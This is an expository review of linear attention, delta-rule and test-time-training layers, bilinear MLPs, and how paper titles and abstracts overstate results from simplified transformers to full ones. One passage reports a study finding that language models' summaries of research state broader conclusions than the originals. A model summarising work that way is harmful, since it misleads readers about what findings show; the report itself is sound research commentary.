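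The values, like the "meta-gradients" of Dai and colleagues, don't have to be related to the answers in a prompt, so the identity doesn't show that the model learns a prompt's task by gradient descent.

### Forgetting as weight decay

Gated DeltaNet, the version that most of the models below use or extend, first shrinks the state by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and then applies the delta rule:

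$$\tilde S = \alpha S, \qquad S \leftarrow \tilde S - \beta\,(\tilde Sk - v)\,k^\top.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the state $(3,7)$ shrinks to $(2.7, 6.3)$ and then becomes $(5, 6.3)$. The value under the other key falls from 7 to 6.3 even though nothing has replaced it.

Su objects that this gate "explicitly breaks the Delta Rule", and prefers a version that computes the error from the old state. That version is a single gradient step on the squared error plus a penalty on the size of $S$. He adds that the two are mathematically equivalent. Multiplying $\beta$ by $\alpha$ and dividing $v$ by $\alpha$ turns his preferred version into the gated one. Even without this substitution, the gated update is an exact gradient step from the shrunken state.

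### Language models with delta-rule layers

Several large language models now use the delta rule in most of their attention layers and keep softmax attention in the rest.

| Model | Linear layers | Linear to softmax layers | Parameters (total, active per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 | 80 billion, 3 billion |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 to 1 | 48 billion, 3 billion |
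| Kimi K3 (2026) | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 to 24 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 | 125 billion, 6 billion |

Alibaba develops the Qwen models, and Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models. Kimi Delta Attention is Gated DeltaNet with a separate $\alpha$ for each coordinate of the key. The sizes of Kimi K3 come from *Kimi K3* (2026), and its layer counts come from SemiAnalysis. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), every Qwen generation from 3.5 to 3.8 has used the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. Not all linear layers in language models use the delta rule. Su notes that MiniMax-01 used linear attention with a decay factor.

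The developers give similar reasons for mixing the two kinds of layer. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-Next*, describes linear attention as fast but weak at recall, and standard attention as compute-intensive and slow when the model is running. It reports that the 3-to-1 mixture consistently beat models with only one kind of attention.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, compared their hybrid with a model of the same size that used only softmax attention. Both were trained with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. They reported scores of 51.0% for the hybrid and 47.2% for the softmax model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On eight long-context tests, the hybrid averaged 54.5 and the softmax model 52.2. But the hybrid scored lower on three of those eight and, after instruction tuning, on two tests of general and coding ability, so the abstract's claim of a sizeable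 margin "across all evaluated tasks" is too strong. A third model, with Gated DeltaNet in place of Kimi Delta Attention, averaged 51.2 on the long-context tests, slightly below the softmax model.

The clearest benefit is efficiency. Three quarters of the layers keep a fixed-size state, which reduces the memory for stored keys and values by up to 75%. The hybrid generated text up to six times as fast with a million-token context.

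The ratio of linear to softmax layers had only a small effect on validation perplexity in smaller models. Perplexity was 5.77 with softmax layers alone, 5.66 with one linear layer per softmax layer, 5.65 with three, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen.

The Qwen team ran a similar comparison for *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), using 25-billion-parameter models trained on 480 billion tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks and the softmax model 49.9%. A third model, which replaced the Gated DeltaNet layers with softmax attention over the last 128 tokens, averaged 51.2%. It therefore achieved about a third of the hybrid's advantage over the softmax model without the delta rule. The team cautions that these results don't show which component causes each improvement.

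Other evidence on the delta rule's contribution is mixed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested two-layer models on copying, recall and tracking stacks, and Mamba-2, which forgets stored values but doesn't correct them, failed all three. But Wang and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet's lead over other linear layers disappeared in hybrids. At 340 million parameters, a hybrid built on HGRN2, a recurrent layer without the delta rule, beat the best purely linear model by 1.2 percentage points. The softmax layers in a hybrid can look up exact tokens, so hybrids may need the delta rule much less than purely linear models do.

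### What the identity covers in these models

In a Gated DeltaNet layer of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the token's vector first passes through a norm and several linear maps. Each query, key and value then goes through a short convolution and a SiLU function, and the layer scales queries and keys to length one. Two further nonlinear functions compute $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The layer updates its state only after these steps. It then reads the state with the query, normalises the result, multiplies it by another gate and maps it back into the residual stream. The MLP block that follows is a mixture-of-experts block, which activates only some of its many small MLPs for each token.

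The identity describes only the update for given $k$, $v$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, not how the network computes these values or what it does with the output.

Those other parts can affect performance as much as the type of attention does. In the Kimi Linear tests, replacing the sigmoid in the output gate with a SiLU-type function raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.81. Replacing all the linear attention layers with softmax attention raised it only to 5.77.

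The identity also does not cover a hybrid model's softmax layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that these layers retrieve information, while linear layers carry the retrieval target in their state and help construct the query. An account of the state update alone would therefore leave out the step where the model retrieves the answer.

### Test-time training layers

The delta rule trains a linear model as the network processes its input. A test-time training (TTT) layer generalises this by allowing any small inner model $f$, including a nonlinear one such as an MLP. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step that brings $f(k)$ closer to $v$, then outputs $f(q)$. As with the delta rule, gradient descent is built into the layer.

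Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, show that many such layers can nevertheless take the form of linear attention. NVIDIA's project page gives the derivation. Suppose the inner model's last layer is linear and has no bias, so that $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for all the earlier layers. A gradient step on the key $k$ changes $W$ by an outer product:

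$$W \leftarrow W + \hat v\,\phi(k)^\top, \qquad \hat v = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(k)}.$$

The same step also changes the earlier layers, from $\phi$ to $\phi'$. The output for the query is then

$$\big(W + \hat v\,\phi(k)^\top\big)\,\phi'(q),$$

which is linear attention with a starting state $W$, the key $\phi(k)$, the value $\hat v$ and the query $\phi'(q)$. Further tokens add further outer products, and momentum only changes the values. The ban on biases is milder than it looks, because a constant entry in $\phi(x)$ can take the place of a bias, as in the path expansion.

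One example is the inner model $f(x) = w\max(0,\theta x)$ with $w = \theta = 1$, trained on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. For the key 1 and the value 3, the model returns 1, so $\hat v = 0.1\cdot(3-1) = 0.2$. One gradient step raises both $w$ and $\theta$ to 1.2. For the query 2, the updated model returns $1.2\cdot 2.4 = 2.88$, and the linear-attention formula gives the same result, $(1 + 0.2\cdot 1)\cdot 2.4 = 2.88$.

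But if the next token also has the key 1, its effective key is 1.2 because $\theta$ has changed. In ordinary linear attention, a token's key doesn't depend on what the layer has already stored, so Rochau's objection to history-dependent changes of coordinates applies here too. The reduction is tighter if the layer trains only $W$ and keeps $\phi$ fixed. With the squared error, the layer's update is then exactly the delta rule with $\phi$ as a feature map.

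Liu and colleagues conclude that TTT layers are learned linear attention and do not memorise keys and values at test time. The algebra can't show which description is right, because the layer satisfies both. Their evidence against memorisation is behaviour that they found to contradict it. They also report that the linear form allows simpler designs and parallel computation without a loss of performance.

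### Bilinear MLP blocks

MLP blocks stopped the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a sum. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, change the block to avoid this. They take the gated MLP of Llama-type models and leave out the SiLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = P\,\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big).$$

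The block is still nonlinear, since it multiplies pairs of input entries, but its output along any direction $u$ is now a quadratic form. A symmetric matrix $Q$, which one can compute from the weights alone, has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors $e_i$ such that

$$u^\top \mathrm{MLP}(x) = x^\top Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i^\top x)^2.$$

This holds for every input to the block. A single neuron that computes $x_1x_2$, for example, has eigenvalues of $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, because

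$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

If only one input is present, the two terms cancel, so the neuron acts as an AND gate.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar structure in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature responds to words such as "not" when other features favour a negative word, and makes words such as "good" more likely. Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. They picked this example by hand, and an approximation using just those two eigenvectors had a correlation of only 0.66 with the feature's actual activity. The full decomposition is exact, but any version short enough to read is approximate. The features also came from sparse autoencoders, a separate method that depends on a dataset.

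The path expansion extends to bilinear blocks, but with many more terms. If a block's input is a sum of path contributions, its output is a sum over pairs of paths. The two-layer attention-only model with 169 paths would have 14,365 pairs, counting each path paired with itself, and one would still have to hold the attention patterns and the norm's divisor fixed. Stacking blocks adds still more terms, because each one can double the degree of the polynomial, and twelve in a row could reach degree 4,096.

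In models of about 30 million parameters, bilinear blocks performed slightly worse than the usual gated MLP. After the same number of passes over the data, the final loss was 1.337 with bilinear blocks and 1.321 with the gated MLP. The gated model needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss. The bilinear blocks ran faster, so with equal training time the losses were nearly the same, at 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for the gated one.

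Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinearity over 120 million tokens and training for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a control model with the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking.

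## How do titles and abstracts state the restrictions?

The title of Pearce and colleagues' paper, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, shows in its first two words that the result is about a modified block. Many other titles refer to transformers in general, although the identity in the paper holds only without the softmax or the MLP blocks. Someone who finds such a paper in a reference list sees only the title, and will learn of the restriction only if they read as far as its first mention.

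### Ten papers compared

The table below covers ten prominent papers picked by hand, so it can't be used to estimate how common any kind of wording is. Nine have already come up. The tenth, *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (Ahn, Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2023), reports experiments on small linear transformers and proves no identity. The last column gives the first place where a reader can learn that the result doesn't cover standard transformers or standard attention.

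| Paper | Title | What it shows | First sign of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katharopoulos and colleagues | Transformers are RNNs: Fast Autoregressive Transformers with Linear Attention | Attention without the exponential has a finite recurrent state | Title, after the colon |
| Ramsauer and colleagues | Hopfield Networks is All You Need | An associative memory's update has the form of attention | Main text |
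| Schlag and colleagues | Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers | Linear attention updates a matrix of fast weights | Title, first word |
| Elhage and colleagues | A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits | An attention-only model's logits are a sum over paths | Introduction |
| von Oswald and colleagues | Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent | One linear attention layer can take a gradient step | Abstract |
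| Dai and colleagues | Why Can GPT Learn In-Context? Language Models Secretly Perform Gradient Descent as Meta-Optimizers | Without the softmax, examples add outer products to a matrix | Section 3.1 |
| Mahankali and colleagues | One Step of Gradient Descent is … Optimal … with One Layer of Linear Self-Attention | The best linear layer takes one gradient step | Title |
| Ahn, Cheng, Song and colleagues | Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization) | Small linear models share some training behaviour with full ones | Title |
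| Dao and Gu | Transformers are SSMs: Generalized Models and Efficient Algorithms Through Structured State Space Duality | Some state-space models equal masked attention without softmax | Abstract |
| Boursier and Boyer | Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime: a Measure-based Perspective | Softmax attention over many Gaussian tokens becomes linear | Title (long prompts), abstract (Gaussian tokens) |

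Half of the titles state a restriction. Dao and Gu give a hint in their abstract that is easy to miss. They connect state-space models with "variants of attention" and call the two families closely related, which is a weaker claim than their title, "Transformers are SSMs". Ramsauer and colleagues equate the Hopfield update with transformer attention in their abstract, and mention the transformer's separate value matrix only in the derivation.

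A title can also include one condition and omit another that matters as much. Boursier and Boyer's title mentions long prompts, but their limit is linear only if the tokens are Gaussian. The abstract gives the Gaussian condition near the start but omits it from the claim near the end that "large-prompt softmax attention inherits the analytical structure of its linear counterpart". The condition does not appear again until the introduction.

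Citations that shorten a title can also drop the restriction. Katharopoulos and colleagues' paper is often cited as just "Transformers are RNNs", which omits the subtitle's restriction to linear attention. Without the words "with One Layer of Linear Self-Attention", the title of Mahankali and colleagues' paper would claim that one step of gradient descent is the optimal in-context learner, which is false because ridge regression predicts better on the same data.

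### From one linear layer to "Transformers"

Von Oswald and colleagues state their restrictions several times, and each time they follow with a more general sentence. In a footnote to the title of the paper's first version, a preprint from December 2022, they joke that an "overconfident Transformer" wrote the title when they asked it to summarise the abstract. They evidently knew that the title went further than the results.

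The abstract of "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" gives the main result with its conditions. The weight construction is for "a single linear self-attention layer" and a regression loss, and the experiments are on "self-attention-only Transformers" with simple regression tasks. The conclusion omits all these conditions: "Thus we show how trained Transformers implement gradient descent in their forward pass." The next sentence restores only the restriction to regression, saying that the understanding extends "at least" to regression problems.

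This order can mislead readers from outside the field. The restrictions are in technical terms such as "linear self-attention", which these readers are likely to skip, and the sentence without technical terms is the most general one in the abstract. They may also know in-context learning only from chatbots, where a prompt might contain a few film reviews labelled as positive or negative. In these experiments, the prompt is a list of numerical vectors, and the model has trained only on such lists.

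The introduction repeats the pattern in three sentences. Von Oswald and colleagues first write that they expect their findings on linear models "to only explain a limited part of a complex process", and that gradient descent may be one of many possible methods. They then say that their approach still offers new evidence for a mechanism of in-context learning. The third sentence begins "We therefore state the following" and introduces a hypothesis about training transformers on autoregressive tasks, in which a model predicts the next item of a sequence. Ordinary language modelling is such a task, so the hypothesis covers GPT, but the evidence given for it comes only from small models trained on regression.

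Calling this a hypothesis is fair because it makes clear that the general claim is unproven. But the caption of the first figure describes the results as confirming that $K$ gradient steps match a trained transformer with $K$ linear layers. In the paper's experiments, this held only for one layer, and the deeper models matched GD++ instead.

In the method section, they call dropping the softmax their "first (and only) departure from the standard model", by which they mean a standard self-attention layer. Even for a single layer, that count is too low. They had already left out the bias terms to simplify the presentation, and a page later they exclude the query token from the keys and values, which they describe as a "minor deviation from full self-attention". Their model also lacks the MLP blocks, layer norm and mask over later tokens of a full transformer.

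The section headings are more precise than the title. The first, "Linear self-attention can emulate gradient descent on a linear regression task", would have been an accurate title. It names the architecture and the task, and "can" implies only that suitable weights exist, not that every trained model has them.

The version published in 2023 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same title but a revised abstract. "We argue" became the softer "we suggest", while "can be closely related" became the firmer "is closely related". Trained transformers now "become mesa-optimizers" rather than "implement gradient descent". A mesa-optimizer is a model that carries out an optimisation of its own as a result of training. The term comes from AI safety research, where it usually refers to much more capable systems, so if anything the new wording sounds more general. The phrases that contain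 the restrictions did not change.

Mahankali and colleagues summarize the same result better in their abstract, where one clause gives the architecture, the number of steps and the task. They write that "one-layer transformers with linear self-attention and no MLP layer" learn to take one gradient step on a least-squares linear regression objective.

### "Secretly" becomes "implicitly"

Dai and colleagues omit the softmax from their derivation, but neither their title nor their abstract mentions this. The missing condition matters more in their case because their claim is about GPT models. The abstract attributes a dual form of gradient descent to "the Transformer attention", as does the introduction. The paper first drops the softmax in section 3.1.

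Dai and colleagues mark the change in their notation by replacing the equals sign with $\approx$ and putting a tilde over the function for the attention output. But in the text that follows, they derive "a dual form of the Transformer attention", without a word such as "approximate" to match the tilde. Even the $\approx$ is generous, because they give no bound on the error.

Dai and colleagues' verbs get weaker from the title to the body of the paper. The title states that language models "perform" gradient descent. In the abstract, they "understand" in-context learning as a kind of implicit fine-tuning. In section 3.2, they compare the two and write that the updates "can both be regarded as gradient descent". Almost any sum of outer products can be regarded this way, which makes the wording in section 3.2 defensible but doesn't justify the title's "perform".

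In the same section, Dai and colleagues write "we find" before listing four properties that prompting and fine-tuning share. Three of these, the use of the same examples, their order and the focus on attention, are choices they made in setting up the fine-tuning, not findings. The fourth, that both perform gradient descent, depends on the linear form of attention.

Dai and colleagues also use "prove" for experimental results, including in the abstract and conclusion. In the introduction, they call the behaviour of prompting and fine-tuning "highly similar" at every level they measured. But in the paper's first version, the cosine similarity between the changes in attention outputs was only 0.07 to 0.21 across the two models and six datasets, whereas identical changes would give 1.

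A 2023 version replaces "secretly" with "implicitly" in the title, and its abstract says that the results "show" the similarity rather than "prove" it. Both changes make the claims more modest. "Secretly" suggests the discovery of a hidden fact, whereas "implicitly" is closer to "in effect". But neither word indicates that the softmax has been removed, and the revised abstract still doesn't mention it.

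Titles of this kind often use the word "secretly". Schlag and colleagues used it in 2021, Razzhigaev and colleagues in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, and Liu and colleagues in 2026 for test-time training layers. The word doesn't mislead in Schlag and colleagues' title, because the subject is "Linear Transformers" and the identity holds for those, apart from normalisation. Razzhigaev and colleagues' subject, "Your Transformer", sounds like it covers any transformer a reader might use. Their near-perfect linearity scores came largely from the residual connection.

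Unlike the first version, the 2023 version of Dai and colleagues' paper also acknowledges that standard attention may work in a more complex way. It appeared in the Findings of ACL 2023, a companion volume to the main meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The main conference's call for papers required a "Limitations" section, which the first version lacked, and this rule may have contributed to the change.

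### The titles of the critics

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, who dispute the link between in-context learning and gradient descent in real language models, changed their title as well. The first version (2023) had a skeptical question as its title, *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, and the second paragraph of its abstract mentioned "weaknesses in prior works". A later version dropped "Really" from the title and began it with "Revisiting the Hypothesis". At ICML 2024 the title began with "Position", the conference's label for papers that argue for a point of view. By then, "limiting assumptions" had replaced "weaknesses" in the abstract. They described the equivalence as an open hypothesis throughout.

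The body of the 2023 version is less open. It contains the heading "ICL≠GD based on order inconsistency" and states flatly that in-context learning is not equivalent to gradient descent. But the order argument rules out only gradient descent on the whole batch of examples. Shen and colleagues give this condition when they define their terms, and they note that one earlier weight construction, by Akyürek and colleagues, processes examples one by one. By leaving the condition out of the heading, they present a result about one kind of gradient descent as a result about gradient descent in general, which is a smaller version of what they object to in others' work.

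Shen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model more clearly. In their notation, ICL and GD refer to ordinary language models and ordinary fine-tuning. With a hat, the same letters refer to models trained on regression prompts and to gradient descent on a small model inside them. This notation makes it hard to switch from one kind to the other unnoticed. They call it "misleading" to draw conclusions about real pretrained transformers from the simplified settings.

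### Plurals, verbs and borrowed words

Much of the ambiguity in these titles comes from generic plural nouns. Linguists call a sentence such as "ducks lay eggs" a generic because it attributes a property to a kind without specifying how many members have it. The sentence counts as true even though male ducks and ducklings don't lay eggs. "Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent" has the same form, and could mean that every transformer does so, that trained ones usually do, or that some transformer can.

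Shen and colleagues' two hypotheses correspond to the "every" and "some" readings. A weight construction proves only that some transformer can do what von Oswald and colleagues' title says, but someone who uses language models is likely to read the title as a claim about all transformers. The ambiguity also makes the title easier to criticize, because a single mismatch refutes the universal reading, which von Oswald and colleagues never asserted in those words.

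The word "are" in a title can also hide restrictions. "Transformers are RNNs" reads like "whales are mammals", as if every transformer were an RNN. "Transformers are SSMs" has the same form, but Dao and Gu's theorem in that paper describes an overlap. Some state-space models are also masked attention without a softmax, but neither family contains the other. A reader can't tell from the title that the equivalence depends on a list of conditions.

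Restrictions are harder to spot when a paper borrows a standard term for something narrower. Mahankali and colleagues use "pre-training loss", the standard term for the loss a language model is trained to minimise on large amounts of text, to mean the squared error on synthetic regression prompts. Their definition makes this clear within the paper, but confusion arises when someone else reports that gradient descent minimises the pre-training loss of a transformer. The word "transformer" causes the same problem, since it covers both GPT-2 and a single layer with no softmax, MLP block or layer norm.

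*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticises four trends, one of which is the misuse of language. This includes giving a technical term a new meaning and choosing names that suggest more than the definition contains. One such name is "meta-gradient", which Dai and colleagues use for an attention value. An attention value is a gradient only relative to some loss, and they specify none. Another trend is failing to separate explanation from speculation. Von Oswald and colleagues did reasonably well here by labelling their general claim a hypothesis.

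A hedge such as "maybe" lowers the reader's confidence in a claim without narrowing it. Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues is certain but narrow, so adding "maybe" to their title would have made the result sound uncertain and still left the title too broad. In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, the second pair of brackets is more useful than the first because it limits the claim to understanding how transformers train. The abstract also describes the model under study as linearised and shallow.

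### Studies of generic wording

DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic Language in Scientific Communication*, examined 1,149 psychology articles and found generic descriptions of the results in about nine out of ten. Generics were more common in the short bullet-point highlights that some journals print than in abstracts. Articles with small samples used them as often as articles with large ones. In experiments, readers judged a finding to be more important when it was stated generically, which gives researchers an incentive to write that way, even if they are unaware of it.

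These results are about people and psychology journals, so we can't use them to estimate how often machine-learning papers overgeneralise. The finding about length probably applies to those papers too, because stating a condition takes up space in either field, and a title has less space than an abstract.

Researchers chose the simplified variants in these identities because the equation fails otherwise, so extending the exact identity to softmax attention is an error. Only a weaker statement, such as an approximate match, could still be true of the full model. A psychologist who tests 200 students and writes about "people" is extrapolating from a sample and may well be right, but the simplified variants aren't a sample of transformers.

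Von Oswald and colleagues joked about a transformer writing an overconfident title, and some language models do often overgeneralise when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. For the worst models, which included some of the newest, 26% to 73% of summaries contained broader conclusions than the original. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more likely.

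That study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Its texts were also mostly medical or general science, where the omitted detail is typically a patient group or a dose. But a summary that turns "this drug worked in these patients" into "this drug works" overgeneralizes in the same way as an abstract that extends a result about a linear attention layer to trained transformers. Someone who asks a chatbot about such an abstract may miss the restriction because either the abstract or the chatbot left it out.

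### In defence of short titles

A title can't list every condition and stay readable. The proposition about gradient descent has eight, from the token format to the absence of normalisation. Researchers also write for specialists, who expect a theorem about transformers to cover a simplified model and who look for the assumptions.

Specialists can find the restrictions. Mahankali and colleagues, for example, summarize von Oswald and colleagues' result in one clause, with enough detail to show that they knew its conditions. Almost all the papers in the table state their main assumptions in the text, usually next to the equation. Papers in this field normally put the assumption at the head of the method section or in a numbered proposition. On this view, readers who miss the restrictions because they stop at the title are themselves responsible.

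This is a good defence against a charge of concealment but a weaker defence of the wording, because the papers also have readers who aren't specialists in this theory. For example, *RAPO*, the paper on safety training, applied the gradient-descent proposition to chains of reasoning by softmax models, where none of the proposition's main conditions hold. Lack of space isn't a convincing defence either. Schlag and colleagues needed only one extra word, "Linear", to state the restriction. The accurate section heading in von Oswald and colleagues' preprint has 11 words, two fewer than the title of Dai and colleagues, and abstracts have far more room.

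Conferences have tried to make it easier for authors to admit restrictions. *ACL’23 Peer Review Policies* tells reviewers that every work has limitations and asks them not to penalise authors for thinking theirs through. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for ACL conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack a limitations section, and doesn't count the section towards the page limit. But the section comes after the conclusion, so a paper can follow the rule and still have an abstract about transformers in general.

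## Which findings from simplified transformers have carried over to full ones?

A paper's title may claim more than the paper proves and still be right about full transformers. Researchers have tested a few findings from simplified transformers on fuller models.

### Approximations and idealisations

In *Approximation and Idealization*, a philosophy of science paper, Norton (2012) distinguishes approximations from idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of the system of interest, while an idealisation is a different system whose properties inexactly describe the first.

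Suppose a ball falls through air that slows it in proportion to its speed. After $t$ seconds its speed is $\frac gk(1-e^{-kt})$, with $g = 9.8$ and, say, $k = 0.1$. The simpler formula $gt$ is exact for an idealised ball falling in a vacuum, and it is a good approximation for short falls through air. After one second it gives 9.8 metres per second, and the true speed is 9.3. The approximation fails for long falls, because the ball in air never exceeds 98 metres per second, while $gt$ grows without limit and reaches 588 after a minute.

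Replacing $e^s$ with $1+s$ in a trained head with small scores is an approximation with a computable error. A linear transformer trained from scratch is an idealisation, with its own weights, minima and path through training. It can share some properties with a softmax model and lack others, so each property needs its own evidence. Norton also warns that systems at an infinite limit can have unexpected or even inconsistent properties. Boursier and Boyer's infinitely long prompt is a mild case, since a word that occurs in it only once has no effect.

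### Induction heads in larger models

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, were discovered in two-layer attention-only models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) looked for them in models with MLP blocks and up to 13 billion parameters, identifying them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This measure includes any benefit from context, whether or not the text contains solved examples.

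Some of the evidence is that, early in training, induction heads form during the same short phase in which in-context learning improves sharply. This phase occurs in models with at least two layers but not in one-layer models.

Something else could have formed in the same phase, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. A one-layer model can't do induction because its key for a token contains no trace of the token before. They let each head mix the two keys,

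$$k'_s = r\,k_s + (1-r)\,k_{s-1},$$

where the head learns the fraction $r$. If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models should now show it too, and they did.

The most direct test was ablation, which removes a head's output from a trained model. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their large models. They relied instead on the timing, on the resemblance to small models, and on individual heads that did induction on random text and also more abstract matching, such as matching a sentence to its translation. They rated their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones.

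Later studies ran the ablations that earlier work lacked. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the small share of heads with the strongest induction behaviour from Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near random guessing. On language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of the examples in the prompt.

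*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two kinds of attention heads in 12 language models: induction heads and "function vector" heads, whose outputs encode the task demonstrated by examples in the prompt. The models' accuracy when given solved examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

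The induction-head circuit carried over well to full transformers, but the claim that it produces most in-context learning has held up less well, at least for prompts that contain solved examples. Olsson and colleagues' loss measure doesn't assess those prompts separately.

### Five features of training

Induction heads are part of a trained model. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, asked whether a linear transformer also resembles a full one during training. They trained three layers of linear attention, with no MLP blocks, on regression prompts with five-dimensional inputs and usually 20 examples. They then compared the results with plots that other researchers had published, mostly for full transformers, and found five shared features:

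1. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, works better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for all weights.
2. The random error in the gradient, which comes from using a small batch of data, has heavy tails. Extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution.
3. The loss surface is less lopsided along Adam's path than along SGD's. The measure is the largest curvature divided by the median one.
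4. The curvature in the direction of each step is smaller for Adam.
5. The curvature grows with the size of the gradient.

On the third feature, SGD's ratio was 1.4 to 3.5 times Adam's in the published measurements on full transformers and 1.6 to 9.6 times Adam's in the linear ones. SGD's ratio was higher in both, but how much higher varied a lot between settings. The fifth feature is the weakest match, because the published plot used for comparison comes from an LSTM, an older recurrent network.

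Ahn and colleagues describe the three-layer model as the simplest setting that still shows all five features. They therefore chose it partly because it agrees with full transformers, which makes that agreement a weaker test, although they say larger linear models behave similarly. They also claim in a heading that the two kinds of model have "the same loss landscape", which five summary statistics can't establish. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they say that the findings lack a solid theoretical foundation and that regression may not capture the features of language data.

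The linear model is more useful for controlled experiments. When Ahn and colleagues gave the inputs heavier tails, the gradient noise also got heavier tails, but Adam's advantage over SGD didn't change noticeably. This fits Kunstner and colleagues' earlier finding that Adam still beats SGD without this noise, when every step uses the whole dataset. Noise therefore can't be the only reason for Adam's advantage.

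Other researchers have drawn broader conclusions from such work. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks* (2025) justifies using linear attention by saying that insights from linearised transformers "generalize well" to nonlinear attention. It then proves how fast the loss of a one-layer linear model converges to zero, but convergence speed isn't one of the five features. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) is more cautious, citing Ahn and colleagues as suggesting that such a theory "may generalize to broader contexts".

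### Merging the key and query matrices

Ahn and colleagues also train the product $W_K^\top W_Q$, which determines the attention scores, as a single matrix, a common simplification in theoretical papers. If the original matrices are large enough, this doesn't change which functions the layer can compute. But gradient descent takes a different path when it adjusts the product directly instead of adjusting $W_K$ and $W_Q$ separately.

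Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, worked out how the loss falls during training on regression, starting from very small weights. When the key and query matrices are merged into one, the loss stays flat for a while and then drops once. When they are separate, it can drop many times, with a plateau before each drop.

The difference comes from the number of small weights that have to grow together. Take inputs with variance $\lambda_1 = 4$ in one direction and $\lambda_2 = 1$ in the other. In the merged model, let $v$ be the value weight and $u_1, u_2$ the merged weights for the two directions. Near zero they grow approximately as

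$$\dot u_i = \lambda_i^2\, v, \qquad \dot v = \lambda_1^2 u_1 + \lambda_2^2 u_2,$$

where the dot means the rate of change. Both directions share the same $v$, so once it grows, both are learned together. With separate matrices that each have rank one, a head needs a value, a key and a query weight to grow in the same direction. If all three have size $v$, then early on $\dot v = \lambda^2v^2$, and leaving the plateau takes a time of about $1/(\lambda^2v_0)$ from a starting size of $v_0$. The second direction therefore takes about 16 times as long as the first.

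For long prompts, the loss in this example falls from 5 to 1 to 0. Each value is the variance still unexplained, as in the linear autoencoder with the same covariance. If training stops on the middle plateau, where the loss is 1, the model performs principal component regression using only the direction with the most variance. For the task $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the query $(1,1)$, it predicts 2 instead of 5. The merged model has no such stage, but both models reach the same solution.

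Merging is therefore harmless in a theorem about the best weights, like that of Mahankali and colleagues, but it can change a result about how training reaches those weights. Zhang and colleagues added the softmax to both versions and again saw one drop with merged matrices and several with separate ones, so this finding carried over from linear to softmax attention.

The pattern of plateaus in the loss may not carry over to the training of language models. With eight-dimensional inputs, key and query matrices of rank one gave eight clear plateaus, rank two gave four and rank four gave two. Heads in language models usually have a much higher rank. Larger starting weights also shorten the plateaus, and with the largest weights tested, the loss decayed smoothly. Zhang and colleagues note that practical starting weights often lie between the small and large extremes. Ahn and colleagues had also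 tried separate key and query matrices and found a "largely similar" loss plot. That doesn't contradict the theory, because they were comparing optimisers and didn't study the limit of very small starting weights.

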